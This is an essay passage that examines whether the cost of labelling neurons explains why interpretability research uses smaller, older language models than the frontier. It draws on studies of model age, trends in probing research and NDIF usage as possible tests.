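Studies of how well language models perform also lag behind the frontier, even though they need only the models' answers and no labels for neurons. This makes annotation a less plausible reason for the lag in interpretability research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 such performance studies with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the 746 papers that stated when they had tested the models, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect uncertain dates.

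*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for studies that compare language models. The median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Journals published most of these studies, and their slow review probably explains part of the delay. An old model is also not necessarily small. Even so, researchers can evidently fall well behind the frontier in work that doesn't involve labeling neurons.

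A more direct test would compare interpretability papers. If annotation costs push researchers towards small models, papers that needed many human labels should study smaller models than papers that needed none. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, but the NDIF team's public list of 184 papers would be a good starting point. Someone would have to record how each paper obtained its labels and compare papers from the same year, since both models and labelling methods changed quickly.

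The available examples suggest that annotation cost was not the main reason for the choice of model. Pando used a small model even though its answers were free. Researchers who probed for syntax could reuse the same treebanks for a model of any size, but BERT and its variants still dominate that literature. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, although the treebanks had not become more expensive. Graichen and colleagues link the decline to Belinkov's criticism of the method, and newer models may also have drawn researchers away.

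Timing gives a weaker test of whether label prices were the main obstacle. Researchers began using GPT-4 to label neurons in 2023, but the size gap was widest in 2024, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the papers in the count came from a survey published in 2024, so many researchers had chosen their models before cheap labels were available. Developers were also releasing larger models, which could also have widened the gap. Repeating the count for 2026 would give a much better answer, because researchers have since had several years to respond to cheaper labels.

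Labelling a given number of features costs about the same in models of the same size, so researchers probably prefer Gemma 2 2B to other models with about two billion parameters because of its tools and existing data. This does not explain why they choose small models.

NDIF could provide another test, because it removes much of the work of running a large model but doesn't change the cost of labelling. If its users moved to very large models for experiments that need few labels, but kept using small ones when they had to label thousands of features, the cost of annotation would be a likely reason. If they moved to large models for both kinds of experiment, computing and engineering had probably been the main obstacles.
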